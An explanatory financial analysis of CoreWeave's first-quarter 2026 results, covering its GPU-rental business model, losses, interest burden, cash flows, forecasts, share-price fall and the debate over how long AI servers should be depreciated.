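# CoreWeave's first-quarter 2026 results: $2.08 billion of revenue and a backlog near $100 billion

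## CoreWeave's business and its growth to the end of 2025

CoreWeave is a cloud computing company based in Livingston, New Jersey. It rents out large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run AI models, to customers including Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. On 7 May 2026 it published its first-quarter results. Revenue was $2.08 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, operating expenses were $2.22 billion and the net loss was $740 million, according to CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the securities regulator. Customers had also signed contracts for another $99.4 billion of revenue not yet earned.

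CoreWeave has a large backlog, but its losses equal more than a third of its revenue. What the company buys, how long it then waits for customers to start paying, and whose money it spends help explain those losses.

### From a leased building to a rented cluster

AI data centres are limited less by floor space than by the power they can draw, so the industry measures capacity in megawatts. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave mostly leases or licenses its data centres from other firms and is only beginning to develop its own, including through a joint venture in Kenilworth, New Jersey. Many of the leases run for years and cover a fixed capacity, and CoreWeave owes the rent whether or not it uses that capacity. It also depends on landlords to finish sites on time, and in November 2025 it announced that one provider was late with several of them.

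All of CoreWeave's GPUs are Nvidia chips because its current customers' contracts specify Nvidia. The company generally orders only what it needs to meet customers' requirements, and it pays mostly with loans secured by the equipment and the payments customers have promised.

CoreWeave then has to make several thousand servers work as one machine. Training a large model spreads a single job over many GPUs that constantly exchange data, so one slow link or failing server can hold up all the others. CoreWeave installs high-speed networking, storage and, where the chips need it, liquid cooling. It also runs its own software, called Mission Control, which engineers use to find and replace faulty machines before a customer's job stalls.

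Finally, CoreWeave rents out the cluster. Customers reserve a set amount of capacity, typically for two to five years, according to the share-sale filing quoted in CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*. The contracts are take-or-pay, so customers pay for the capacity made available to them whether or not they use it. CoreWeave also sells computing by the hour, but customer commitments brought in 98% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

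Take-or-pay contracts shift the risk of ordering too much capacity to the customer. They don't protect CoreWeave if a data center is late, because the customer owes nothing until the capacity is available.

The large general clouds, often called hyperscalers, also rent out GPUs. For Amazon, Microsoft and Google, this is one business among many, and they can pay for new data centres with profits from the others. CoreWeave has no such businesses to draw on. It belongs to a group of newer companies, known as neoclouds, that mainly rent out GPUs. Jander (2025), in *CoreWeave IPO Filing Offers a Glimpse Inside*, named Crusoe, Lambda and Vultr as other alternatives to the hyperscalers. CoreWeave counts the hyperscalers as its main competitors, but several of them also rent from it. CoreWeave argues that it gets each new generation of Nvidia hardware running sooner, on infrastructure designed only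 for AI work. If a hyperscaler catches up on speed or finishes enough of its own data centres, it has less reason to rent.

### One cluster on paper

A hypothetical cluster makes the accounting easier to follow. Suppose a company spends $600 million on servers and networking, borrowing $500 million of that at 10% interest. Each year it pays $30 million in rent on the building and $10 million for power and staff. One customer signs a five-year take-or-pay contract at $200 million a year, or $1 billion in total.

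When a customer signs a five-year, $1 billion contract, the company adds $1 billion to its backlog but records no revenue yet. It records revenue evenly as it provides the service, at $200 million a year, even if the customer prepays. A $150 million prepayment adds that amount to the company's cash and creates an equal liability, called deferred revenue, which shrinks as the company delivers the prepaid service.

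The $600 million is capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets. The company spreads this cost over the years it expects to use the machines, rather than recording an expense when it pays. Each year's share is called depreciation. CoreWeave assumes it will use its servers for six years, so depreciation here is $100 million a year. That figure depends heavily on the six-year assumption.

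In a full year, the cluster brings in $200 million of revenue. Subtracting $100 million of depreciation and $40 million for rent, power and staff leaves operating income of $60 million, which is the profit before financing costs. Interest takes $50 million, leaving $10 million before tax, and net income is what remains after tax. So in a year when the loan is still at its full size, a cluster with a healthy-looking 30% operating margin earns its owners only 5% of revenue before tax. The cluster generates more cash than profit because depreciation isn't a payment. After running costs and interest, the company has $110 million it can use to pay down the loan, which lowers the interest in later years.

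CoreWeave also often cites adjusted EBITDA, which excludes interest, tax, depreciation, share-based pay and a few other items. For the invented cluster, it would be $160 million. Adjusted EBITDA is a fair guide to the cash available for lenders, but it is of little use as a measure of profit in a business whose main cost is machines that wear out or go out of date.

With a six-month delay, the lease begins on 1 January, but the machines arrive, the lender pays out and the contract starts only on 1 July. In that first calendar year the company records $100 million of revenue, against $50 million of depreciation, a full year's rent of $30 million, $5 million for power and staff and $25 million of interest. The cluster therefore loses $10 million in its first year, then makes $10 million in its second.

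If the company opens one such cluster in the first year, three more in the second and nine more in the third, and repays none of the loans during those three years, its accounts are as follows.

| Year | Clusters at year end | Revenue ($m) | Operating income ($m) | Interest ($m) | Result before tax ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| 2 | 4 | 500 | 105 | 125 | −20 |
| 3 | 13 | 1,700 | 375 | 425 | −50 |

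Revenue rises seventeenfold and the loss fivefold, although every cluster makes money from its second year on. If the company stopped building after year three, the thirteen clusters would earn $130 million before tax in year four.

The arithmetic behind this favourable reading of a fast-growing builder's losses is sound, but the reading holds only if the mature clusters are profitable. If the customer paid $180 million a year instead of $200 million, each cluster would lose $10 million in a full year before its loan is repaid, and revenue and losses would still rise together while the company expanded. From the outside, that company would look much like one whose mature clusters make money. CoreWeave reports its whole business as one segment, so investors can't look up how its two-year-old clusters are doing and have to infer it from the contracts, the interest rates and the life of the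 chips.

### From Ethereum mining to a $40 share

The company began in September 2017 as Atlantic Crypto. Its founders, among them the commodities traders Michael Intrator, Brian Venturo and Brannin McBee, bought GPUs to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that people could then earn by running computations on such chips. Mining became much less profitable after cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2018. The founders renamed the company CoreWeave in 2019 and launched a cloud platform in 2020 to rent the GPUs to others.

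In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a design that needs no mining (the Merge). According to The Block, CoreWeave was already doing AI work and turned to it more fully once mining was no longer an option. The timing was lucky, since OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months later. CoreWeave's revenue grew from $15.8 million in 2022 to $228.9 million in 2023 and $1.92 billion in 2024, according to share-sale filing figures in Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* (2025).

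CoreWeave went public in March 2025. It sold 37 million shares at $40 each, raising $1.4 billion after the underwriters' fees, compared with the roughly $4 billion that a Bloomberg report cited by Jander had said it might raise. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 28 March. One reason for investors to be cautious was that more than half of CoreWeave's revenue came from a single customer, as stated in the headline of *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025's first big tech IPO* (Garfinkle, 2025).

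### The results for 2025

That customer was Microsoft, which provided 62% of revenue in 2024 and 67% in 2025. No other customer reached 10% in 2025, and about 85% of that year's revenue growth came from existing customers. The backlog became less concentrated during 2025 as CoreWeave signed new contracts, including large commitments from OpenAI and Meta, though these had yet to bring in much revenue. At the end of the year no single customer made up more than 35% of the backlog, compared with 85% at the start.

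The three years for which the annual report gives full accounts show how the business changed as it grew.

| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 229 | 1,915 | 5,131 |
| Cost of revenue | 69 | 493 | 1,453 |
| Technology and infrastructure | 131 | 961 | 2,929 |
| Sales, marketing and administration | 43 | 137 | 795 |
| Operating income (loss) | (14) | 324 | (46) |
| Gain (loss) on fair value adjustments | (534) | (756) | 27 |
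| Interest expense, net | (28) | (361) | (1,229) |
| Net loss | (594) | (863) | (1,167) |

CoreWeave's revenue rose 168% in 2025, to $5.13 billion. Its net loss rose 35%, to about $1.2 billion, but without fair value adjustments the loss grew much faster than revenue, from about $107 million in 2024 to about $1.19 billion in 2025, roughly eleven times as much. These adjustments are accounting entries for warrants and similar rights tied to CoreWeave's own shares, and they made up most of the 2023 and 2024 losses. As the shares became more valuable, so did the rights, and CoreWeave had to book the increase as a loss even though it paid nobody. CoreWeave's adjusted net loss, which also excludes share-based pay, rose from $65 million to $606 million.

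Interest explains most of that. It came to $1.23 billion in 2025, or 24% of revenue, up from 19% in 2024. Total debt grew from $7.9 billion to $21.4 billion over the year.

CoreWeave went from an operating profit of $324 million to an operating loss of $46 million because share-based pay rose from $31 million to $630 million in the year of its stock market listing. Part of that rise came from employees' shares that counted as an expense only once the company went public. Adjusted operating income, which leaves out share-based pay and acquisition costs, rose from $356 million to $666 million but fell from 19% of revenue to 13%. Late-starting leases like the invented company's would reduce the margin in this way, and so would weaker pricing.

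CoreWeave's cost of revenue, which was only 28% of revenue in 2025, excludes the depreciation of its servers. It includes rent, power, data centre staff and the depreciation of power equipment. Server depreciation is recorded under technology and infrastructure, where depreciation and amortisation came to $2.3 billion. This is surely a direct cost for a company that rents out servers, so the 72% gross margin overstates what CoreWeave keeps after direct costs. That margin is comparable with another cloud company's only if both record server depreciation in the same place.

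CoreWeave's cash flows followed a similar pattern to the invented cluster's. Operations brought in $3.1 billion despite the loss, because depreciation uses no cash and customers paid for part of their contracts upfront. CoreWeave spent $10.3 billion on property and equipment. Lenders and shareholders provided a net $9.3 billion, which covered the difference.

On its February 2026 earnings call, CoreWeave reported $9.4 billion of construction in progress, meaning equipment and fittings not yet in service. That was close to a third of the $30.6 billion of property and equipment on its balance sheet. These assets don't yet earn revenue or depreciate, and CoreWeave adds some of the interest on them to their recorded cost instead of expensing it immediately. Part of what CoreWeave spent on building in 2025 will therefore appear on the income statement in later years as depreciation.

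CoreWeave's physical capacity kept pace with its spending. Active power, the capacity already running customers' computers, rose from about 70 megawatts at the end of 2023 to 360 a year later and more than 850 at the end of 2025, across 43 data centres. Contracted power, which includes sites not yet running, was about 3,100 megawatts. More than 70% of that still needed buildings finished or machines installed.

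The backlog had grown faster still, from about $15 billion to $66.8 billion. CoreWeave defines backlog as remaining performance obligations, the accounting-standard measure of contracted revenue not yet recognised, plus other amounts it expects from committed contracts. All of it depends on CoreWeave delivering the service. At its 2025 rate of revenue, the company would need thirteen years to work through the backlog, but the contracts run for about five years on average, so it had in effect committed itself to quickly becoming several times larger.

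### The forecasts of February 2026

When it announced these results on 26 February 2026, CoreWeave forecast 2026 revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion, capital expenditure of $30 billion to $35 billion, and more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of December. Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025* (2026) also reports the revenue forecast.

CoreWeave's 2026 revenue apparently depended mainly on how fast it could build, rather than on demand, since Intrator, the chief executive, told analysts that the company was "virtually sold out in 2026" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A crude calculation suggests that the revenue forecast left little room for delay. In the last quarter of 2025, CoreWeave earned revenue at a yearly rate of $6.3 billion on an average of perhaps 720 active megawatts, or a little under $9 million per megawatt. If power then rose evenly from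 850 to 1,700 megawatts over 2026, the same rate would yield about $11 billion. To reach $12 billion, CoreWeave needed to add the new capacity early in the year, earn more per megawatt, or exceed its power target. The forecast was plausible because newer chips may well rent for more per megawatt, but a few late buildings could cause CoreWeave to miss it.

CoreWeave planned to spend between two and two and a third times as much in 2026 as in 2025, when its capital expenditure was $14.9 billion by its own measure. The increase looked larger in SiliconANGLE's comparison, which used the $10.31 billion in cash that CoreWeave paid out in 2025. The planned spending was well over twice the revenue forecast for 2026. CoreWeave had ended 2025 with $6.9 billion of cash, securities and loans it had arranged but not yet drawn, and its operations had brought in $3.1 billion that year. Unless customers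 prepaid on a far larger scale, it would have to borrow most of the money for 2026 or raise it by selling shares.

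## First-quarter 2026 results: revenue, costs and the loss

The first quarter of 2026 was an early test of whether CoreWeave could build fast enough to meet those forecasts. Revenue rose 32% from the previous quarter, and active power passed 1 gigawatt. But costs rose faster than revenue, and the operating margin fell to nearly zero even on a measure that excludes share-based pay.

The income statement in CoreWeave's quarterly report runs as follows.

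| $ million | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Share of Q1 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 982 | 2,078 | 100% |
| Cost of revenue | 262 | 716 | 34% |
| Technology and infrastructure | 561 | 1,273 | 61% |
| Sales and marketing | 11 | 69 | 3% |
| General and administrative | 175 | 164 | 8% |
| Total operating expenses | 1,009 | 2,222 | 107% |
| Operating loss | (27) | (144) | (7%) |
| Gain on fair value adjustments | 27 | – | – |
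| Interest expense, net | (264) | (536) | (26%) |
| Other income (expense), net | (5) | 24 | 1% |
| Loss before tax | (269) | (656) | (32%) |
| Income tax | (46) | (84) | (4%) |
| Net loss | (315) | (740) | (36%) |

### Revenue and operating costs

Revenue rose by $1.1 billion from a year earlier, with new customers contributing about 62% of the increase. Existing customers had provided most of the growth in 2025. Contracts that CoreWeave signed that year had probably begun to generate revenue.

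Cost of revenue, which excludes server depreciation, nearly tripled, rising by $454 million. Rent accounted for $249 million of the increase, and electricity and other utilities for $85 million.

Technology and infrastructure is the largest expense line. It covers depreciation of servers and networking equipment, software subscriptions, and the pay of the engineers who develop the platform and keep the machines running. It also includes $104 million of research and development. Depreciation is by far the largest part, and accounts for about $642 million of the line's $712 million increase. Across the whole company, depreciation and amortisation came to $1,147 million, or 55% of revenue, compared with 45% a year earlier.

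Sales and marketing expense grew sixfold from a small base, as CoreWeave hired staff and spent $23 million more on advertising and sponsorship. General and administrative expense, which covers finance, legal, personnel and similar departments, fell slightly because the year-earlier quarter included a one-off charge for employees' shares, triggered by the stock market listing in March 2025. Total share-based pay went from $184 million, nearly all of it one-off, to $153 million, which is a recurring cost.

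### Interest and tax

Interest of $536 million accounts for most of the difference between the operating loss of $144 million and the net loss of $740 million. About $427 million of the interest was on loans, bonds and equipment financing. Most of the other $109 million probably relates to customer prepayments. When a customer pays long in advance, accounting rules treat the money partly as a loan from the customer, so CoreWeave records interest that it never pays out and correspondingly more revenue later.

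CoreWeave also added $97 million of interest to the cost of assets under construction, up from $13 million a year earlier. If it had expensed that interest too, its interest expense would have been $633 million, or 30% of revenue.

CoreWeave recorded an $84 million tax charge despite a pre-tax loss of $656 million. It owed very little of that immediately, because $79 million was deferred tax. US tax rules let a company deduct the cost of new equipment faster than it depreciates the equipment in its accounts, which lowers its tax bills now and raises them later. The company has to record those later bills as a cost today.

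Losses normally reduce a company's tax, because it can set them against future profits. It records the expected tax saving as an asset, but only if it will probably be able to use the saving. CoreWeave doesn't expect to use all of its US tax benefits, so it has reduced the asset by what is called a valuation allowance. Its accounts therefore include future tax bills in full but only part of the future savings. On a call with analysts on 7 May, chief financial officer Nitin Agrawal said he expected a broadly similar tax rate for the rest of 2026, according to FactSet's transcript, *CoreWeave, Inc. (CRWV) Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

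The net loss was $1.40 a share, the same as in the first quarter of 2025. The total loss more than doubled, but so did the average number of shares, which rose from 246 million to 527 million, largely because of the listing.

### Adjusted EBITDA, adjusted operating income and the interest bill

The press release in CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) gives two measures that look better than the operating loss. CoreWeave reconciles adjusted EBITDA to the net loss, but both measures take fewer steps to derive from the operating loss.

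| $ million, Q1 2026 | Adjusted EBITDA | Adjusted operating income |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | (144) | (144) |
| Add back share-based pay | 153 | 153 |
| Add back acquisition-related costs | 1 | 1 |
| Add back depreciation and amortisation | 1,147 | 11 |
| Adjusted result | 1,157 | 21 |
| As a share of revenue | 56% | 1% |
| Left after net interest of 536 | 621 | (515) |

The $11 million is the amortisation of software, customer relationships and trade names that CoreWeave gained by buying other companies. The two measures otherwise differ only in the depreciation of CoreWeave's own equipment and software.

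Adjusted EBITDA was 2.2 times the interest bill, down slightly from 2.3 times a year earlier, while adjusted operating income fell from 62% of the interest bill to 4%. The EBITDA ratio is more useful to lenders, but it doesn't account for repayments of principal. CoreWeave repaid $1,335 million of debt during the quarter, more than twice the $621 million of adjusted EBITDA left after interest.

Both measures leave out share-based pay, which uses no cash but gives part of the company to employees. This pay was 7% of revenue, and including it turns a small operating profit into an operating loss. CoreWeave also reports an adjusted net loss, which does include interest and tax and was $589 million, up from $150 million a year earlier.

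The adjusted operating margin fell about 16 percentage points from 17% in the first quarter of 2025, mainly because CoreWeave spent more on buildings, power and machines for each dollar of revenue. Excluding share-based pay from each line, growth in cost of revenue accounts for about eight of those points, technology and infrastructure for about seven, and sales and marketing for another two. Savings on administration offset a little of the decline.

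### Whether the margin had reached its low point

Agrawal told analysts that CoreWeave still expected 1% to be the low point for its margin, which would return to "low double-digits" by the fourth quarter. He called the problem "timing based, not economic". CoreWeave starts paying for the lease and electricity when a landlord hands over a building with power, and it depreciates the servers while installing and testing them. That work takes one to two months on average and brings in no revenue. Agrawal said a new deployment typically has a contribution margin in the mid-20s by the third month, according to FactSet's transcript. The term seems to mean what a deployment earns after its own costs, including depreciation, but before company overheads and interest.

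A rough calculation supports much of this. If all of the quarter's revenue had carried a 25% contribution margin, CoreWeave would have had about $520 million left before overheads. Research, sales and administration cost about $250 million without share-based pay. Subtracting that leaves $270 million, or 13% of revenue, which is close to the margin Agrawal forecast for the end of the year. CoreWeave actually had $21 million left, so capacity that wasn't yet earning must account for about $250 million of extra cost.

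On the same assumptions, each megawatt costs about $560,000 a month to run. CoreWeave's active power grew by about 150 megawatts during the quarter, and one to two months of preparation for that much capacity would cost $85 million to $170 million. Sites still in preparation at the end of March could well account for the rest, since the company had to add another 700 megawatts by December. The balance sheet partly supports this. The cost of technology equipment in service rose 27% in three months, from $20.9 billion to $26.6 billion, while active power rose by about 18%. The difference could mean that many servers were already depreciating in halls that had not yet opened, or that newer servers cost more per megawatt.

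Intrator's version of the argument is less convincing. He said that adding 300 megawatts to a base of 50 hurts the margin far more than adding 50 megawatts to a base of 2,000. That is true, but CoreWeave's active power grew by an average of 24% a quarter in 2025, when its adjusted operating margin was 13%. Active power grew more slowly in the first quarter of 2026, yet the margin fell to 1%. So the relative size of the additions can't be the whole explanation. Preparation may have taken longer or cost more than before, or some newer contracts may earn less. Intrator also said that rental prices for older chips had risen, which is evidence against a general weakness in pricing, but most of CoreWeave's revenue comes from contracts with prices set earlier.

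Even if Agrawal was right about the timing, a margin recovery alone wouldn't make CoreWeave profitable. Interest was 26% of revenue in the first quarter, about the same as a mature deployment's margin before overheads. Interest also needs to grow more slowly than revenue, either because the company pays off loans on older clusters or borrows at lower rates for new ones.

### Cash in and cash out

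CoreWeave's operations brought in $2,984 million of cash, compared with $61 million a year earlier. Most of the increase came from working capital, the money tied up in unpaid bills and advance payments between a company and its customers and suppliers.

The net loss of $740 million includes $1,708 million of costs that used no cash in the quarter, mainly depreciation. Adding these back gives an inflow of $968 million, compared with $458 million in the first quarter of 2025. This part of the cash flow therefore roughly doubled, in line with revenue.

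The other $2,016 million came from changes in working capital. Customers paid down $1,042 million of what they owed, CoreWeave's unpaid operating bills grew by $960 million, and advance payments from customers added $575 million. These were partly offset by the $471 million CoreWeave put into prepaid expenses and other assets, and lease liabilities used another $90 million.

Multiplying the quarter's cash flow by four would not give a reliable annual figure, because CoreWeave can collect an old invoice only once and will eventually have to pay its suppliers. Prepayments are more likely to recur while the company keeps signing contracts. Deferred revenue fell from $8.2 billion to $7.5 billion during the quarter, even though customers were paying in advance, mainly because CoreWeave moved $1.3 billion of it to a separate item called customer liabilities.

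CoreWeave spent $7.695 billion on property and equipment, $4.7 billion more than the cash its operations generated. It borrowed $3.29 billion and repaid $1.335 billion of debt, and Nvidia bought $2 billion of its shares. CoreWeave's cash, including restricted cash, fell by $810 million to $3.32 billion.

Agrawal gave a lower figure for capital expenditure, $6.8 billion. It differs from the figure in the cash flow statement because the two count equipment at different times. The recorded cost of CoreWeave's property and equipment rose by $6,992 million in the quarter. Subtracting the $205 million increase in construction in progress leaves $6,787 million, which matches Agrawal's figure. CoreWeave's measure therefore appears to count equipment when it goes into service, whether or not the company has paid the supplier.

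The cash flow statement records equipment purchases when CoreWeave pays for them, and in early 2026 the company was paying many bills from late 2025. Unpaid equipment bills fell from $6.36 billion at the end of December to $4.59 billion at the end of March, according to OpenCapital, a financial data site. CoreWeave converted $1.47 billion of these bills into debt under financing agreements with equipment makers instead of paying them in cash. This amount is excluded from both the cash paid for equipment and the cash raised from lenders, so the cash flow statement understates how much the company relied on credit.

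### Weaknesses in the accounting controls

The quarterly figures are unaudited, which is normal. However, CoreWeave's management concluded that its disclosure controls were not effective at the end of March because of material weaknesses in its financial reporting. A material weakness is a flaw serious enough to create a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or catch a significant error in its accounts.

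CoreWeave lists inadequate controls over the computer systems that feed its accounts, too little separation of duties between staff, and too few qualified people in accounting, finance and operations. It says the problems began when it was a fast-growing private company and haven't caused a material misstatement. It has hired staff and consultants to fix them.

There is no evidence here that any of the figures are wrong, but these weaknesses matter more at CoreWeave than at a company with few physical assets. Staff have to record when billions of dollars of equipment enter service, which determines when depreciation begins and interest becomes an expense. A mistake of a few weeks on a large site could change profit by more than the $21 million of adjusted operating income CoreWeave reported.

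### The May forecasts

Revenue of $2.08 billion exceeded the roughly $1.97 billion that analysts had expected, according to SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave ups its spending forecast as revenue guidance falls short* (2026). Excluding one-off items, the loss was $1.11 a share, more than the 89 cents that analysts surveyed by Zacks had forecast, AP (2026) reported.

CoreWeave then gave its forecasts for the second quarter and updated those for the year.

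| | CoreWeave's forecast, 7 May | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 revenue | $2.45–2.60 billion | Analysts expected about $2.69 billion |
| Q2 adjusted operating income | $30–90 million | Analysts expected about $154 million |
| Q2 interest expense | $650–730 million | $536 million in Q1 |
| Q2 capital expenditure | $7–9 billion | $6.8 billion in Q1 |
| 2026 revenue | $12–13 billion | Unchanged |
| 2026 adjusted operating income | $900 million–1.1 billion | Unchanged |
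| 2026 capital expenditure | $31–35 billion | Previously $30–35 billion |
| Annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $18–19 billion | Previously $17–19 billion |

The analysts' figure for second-quarter operating income is less certain than the revenue figure. It comes from a news summary, Particle.news' *CoreWeave Shares Drop 11% After Q2 Forecast Misses Estimates*.

CoreWeave kept its full-year revenue forecast of $12 billion to $13 billion but gave a low forecast for the second quarter, so meeting the full-year target would require much higher revenue after June. At the midpoint of the second-quarter range, first-half revenue would be $4.6 billion. The company would then need $3.7 billion to $4.2 billion in each of the last two quarters, close to double the first-quarter figure.

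Profit was weighted even more heavily toward the second half. Brent Thill, an analyst at Jefferies, calculated that adjusted operating income would be $81 million in the first half and $919 million in the second, which implies a second-half margin of about 12%. Since Agrawal expected low double digits by the fourth quarter, the margin would have to rise from about 2% to somewhere near 10% in the third. Agrawal replied that capacity doesn't come online at a steady rate and that the company was on schedule. Intrator added that the company had already ordered the overwhelming majority of the components for 2026, and that no single data centre provider supplied more than 17% of its active capacity.

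CoreWeave forecast about $1 billion of adjusted operating income for all of 2026, which would not cover the roughly $1.2 billion of interest it forecast for the first six months.

Mark Murphy of JPMorgan asked why CoreWeave hadn't raised its revenue forecast after a good first quarter, since leaving it unchanged meant the company now expected slightly less revenue from the rest of the year. Agrawal answered that CoreWeave still had almost nothing left to sell in 2026, so higher demand would show up in the revenue rate at the end of the year and in 2027.

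Agrawal attributed the higher floor for capital expenditure to component prices. Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley asked who would bear the cost. Intrator said CoreWeave is largely protected because it includes component prices in what it charges and has purchase orders in hand when it prices a contract. That is reassuring for future contracts, but for older ones, which Murphy asked about, it is harder to reconcile with the new forecast. If CoreWeave had fixed all its costs before signing, more expensive components shouldn't have raised its spending for 2026, a year it had nearly sold out. Intrator said the change covered only small parts of the equipment bill. An extra $1 billion spread over six years would add about $170 million a year to depreciation, plus interest, which is modest relative to forecast revenue of $12 billion or more but significant relative to forecast operating income of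 $1 billion.

CoreWeave's second-quarter revenue was $2.58 billion, near the top of the forecast range, and its net loss was $626 million, according to Axios' *Understanding the surge in CoreWeave's stock* (2026).

### The fall in the shares

CoreWeave's shares fell on both 7 and 8 May. They closed at $137.98 on Wednesday 6 May and $128.84 on Thursday 7 May, a drop of 6.6%, according to Twelve Data's *Historical data* (2026). Some reports, including Parameter's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Stock Drops 6% as Q1 Revenue Doubles*, attribute this first fall to the results, but CoreWeave published them after the market closed that Thursday.

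After the results, CoreWeave's shares lost more than 9% in after-hours trading, according to Quartz (2026). On Friday they closed at $114.15, down 11.4% from Thursday's close, a figure that Motley Fool's *Why CoreWeave Stock Plummeted Today* (2026) also gives. Over two days, they fell 17%.

Part of the fall may have been a correction, as the shares had risen 31% in the six trading days before 7 May. Even after Friday's fall, they were above their 28 April close. Investors who had just paid that much more were presumably hoping for a higher full-year forecast, but CoreWeave left it unchanged and forecast a weak second quarter and more spending. The price didn't recover quickly, however, and on 19 May the shares closed just below $100.

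Analysts disagreed about how much the loss mattered. Andrew Rocco, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told SiliconANGLE that CoreWeave was engaged in a "classic land-grab", giving up profit now to gain scale and market share. He saw the backlog as a sign that the strategy was working. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research was more guarded, because CoreWeave still had to find the money to build the capacity needed to fulfil that backlog. He also thought it would need a broader range of services as customers moved from training models to running them. Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Q1 FY 2026* noted that CoreWeave was paying to build quickly while it waited for revenue and margins to catch up.

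The first-quarter numbers seem to support Mueller's caution more than Rocco's expectation of high-margin recurring income later on. A contribution margin in the mid-20s percent, before overheads and interest, isn't high. CoreWeave could still earn good returns if customers keep renting the machines after it has repaid the loans and fully depreciated the equipment, but that depends on how long the chips remain worth renting.

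## How long the chips last, and what that does to the loss

CoreWeave's largest expense in the first quarter was $1,147 million of depreciation and amortisation, most of which depends on the company's estimate that servers last six years. If it had assumed four years, the quarter's $21 million of adjusted operating income would have been a loss of nearly half a billion dollars.

### The lives that cloud companies assume

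CoreWeave last changed its estimate of the equipment's useful life on 1 January 2023, raising it from five years to six. The company attributed this to advances in hardware, software and data centre design in its annual report. The change lowered 2023 expenses by only $20 million because CoreWeave owned so little equipment then. About two-thirds of the technology equipment in service at the end of March 2026 had been added since the end of 2024, so the company has hardly any experience of its own with six-year-old AI servers.

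| Company | Assumed server life | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Up from 5 in January 2023 |
| Amazon | 6 years, but 5 for some equipment | Some equipment down from 6 in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | Up from 4 in July 2022 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 6 years | Reached 6 by 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | Up from 5 in January 2025 |

These choices have a large effect on profits. Longer assumed lives cut Alphabet's depreciation by $3.9 billion in 2023, according to TechRadar. In 2025, a shorter life added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation and a longer one cut Meta's by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs. Some later changes have little to do with AI chips. CTech reported that Meta extended the lives of some non-AI servers to seven years, and CFO Dive reported that the change Microsoft announced in July 2026 covers data centre and office buildings.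 theCUBE Research expects Nvidia's faster release cycle to shorten the usual six-year life towards five.

Amazon shortened its useful-life estimate on the same day that Meta lengthened its own. Amazon cited faster technical progress, especially in AI, whereas CoreWeave had cited technical progress as a reason for a longer life. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, argues that such differences don't show that anyone is misreporting. Accounting rules define useful life as the period over which a particular company expects to use an asset, and companies replace their machines on different schedules. Overly optimistic estimates also tend to become apparent eventually. Amazon took about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment that it decided to retire early.

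The same six years means something different at CoreWeave because it has to find another company willing to rent an ageing server, whereas Amazon or Google can move one to its own shopping site or search engine.

### What a shorter life would do to the loss

If all $1,147 million of depreciation and amortization came from assets with a six-year life, a five-year life would have added about $230 million to the quarter's expenses and a four-year life about $570 million. Both figures are too high, because the total also covers software, acquired intangibles and data centre equipment, some of which CoreWeave depreciates over up to twelve years.

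A closer estimate uses technology equipment alone. CoreWeave had an average of about $23.8 billion of it in service during the quarter. Spreading that amount over six years gives about $990 million a quarter.

| Server life | Added expense, whole charge ($m) | Added expense, technology equipment only ($m) | Adjusted operating income on the second estimate ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | – | – | 21 |
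| 5 years | 230 | 200 | −180 |
| 4 years | 570 | 500 | −470 |

On the second estimate, ignoring tax, the net loss of $740 million would have been about $940 million with a five-year life and $1.24 billion with a four-year one. Adjusted EBITDA and the cash CoreWeave has already spent on the machines would be the same in every row. A shorter life only brings the expense forward, since total depreciation can't exceed what the equipment cost.

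The $570 million is an upper bound only for a company that had used a four-year life from the start. Under US rules, a company applies a new estimate to future periods without restating past ones, so if it shortens the life partway through, it must write off the remaining value faster. In the invented cluster with $600 million of machines, $500 million is left after one year of a six-year life. Switching to a four-year life spreads that over three years, at $167 million a year instead of the $150 million it would have been with four years from the start. CoreWeave's accumulated depreciation suggests that its equipment is, on average, a little under a year into its life, so a switch to four years in early 2026 could have added about $650 million a quarter until the existing machines were written off. The amount also grows with the fleet, and CoreWeave's spending plans for 2026 would roughly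 double it by December.

### The case for a shorter life

Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the US housing market before 2008, made the dispute prominent in November 2025. He wrote on X that stretching useful lives to boost earnings was "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", and that chips with a two-to-three-year product cycle didn't justify longer lives, according to The Wealth Advisor's *‘Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Accuses AI Hyperscalers Of Artificially Boosting Earnings*. He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Burry was writing about the hyperscalers, Oracle and Meta in particular. His estimate doesn't give a figure for CoreWeave, but CoreWeave buys the same kind of chips and assumes a life at least as long.

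A new generation of chips does more work for each dollar and each unit of electricity, so its owners can charge less for a given job. That lowers what anyone will pay for older chips. A company that records equal depreciation every year then reports profits that are too high at first and too low later.

An old chip keeps working after Nvidia releases a new one, so a two-year product cycle doesn't by itself imply a two-year life. How fast rents fall matters more. The hypothetical cluster rents for $200 million a year and costs $40 million a year to run. Suppose market rents halve every two years. When the five-year contract ends, the cluster can earn only about $35 million a year, less than it costs to run, so the owner switches it off with $100 million still on the books. If rents instead halve over the five years, the cluster earns $60 million a year after running costs, and the owner recovers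 the last $100 million in 20 months. A six-year life is too long in the first case and arguably too short in the second.

Brightman, cited in Fortune (2026), uses a stricter test, under which a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers depreciation, operating costs and the cost of capital. To pass, the cluster would have to earn $140 million in rent plus a return for lenders and shareholders. This is a sensible way to judge whether the investment was good, but it doesn't tell an owner when to stop using the machines. Because the purchase price has already been spent, the owner should keep renting them out for anything above $40 million, unless newer machines could earn more from the same building and power.

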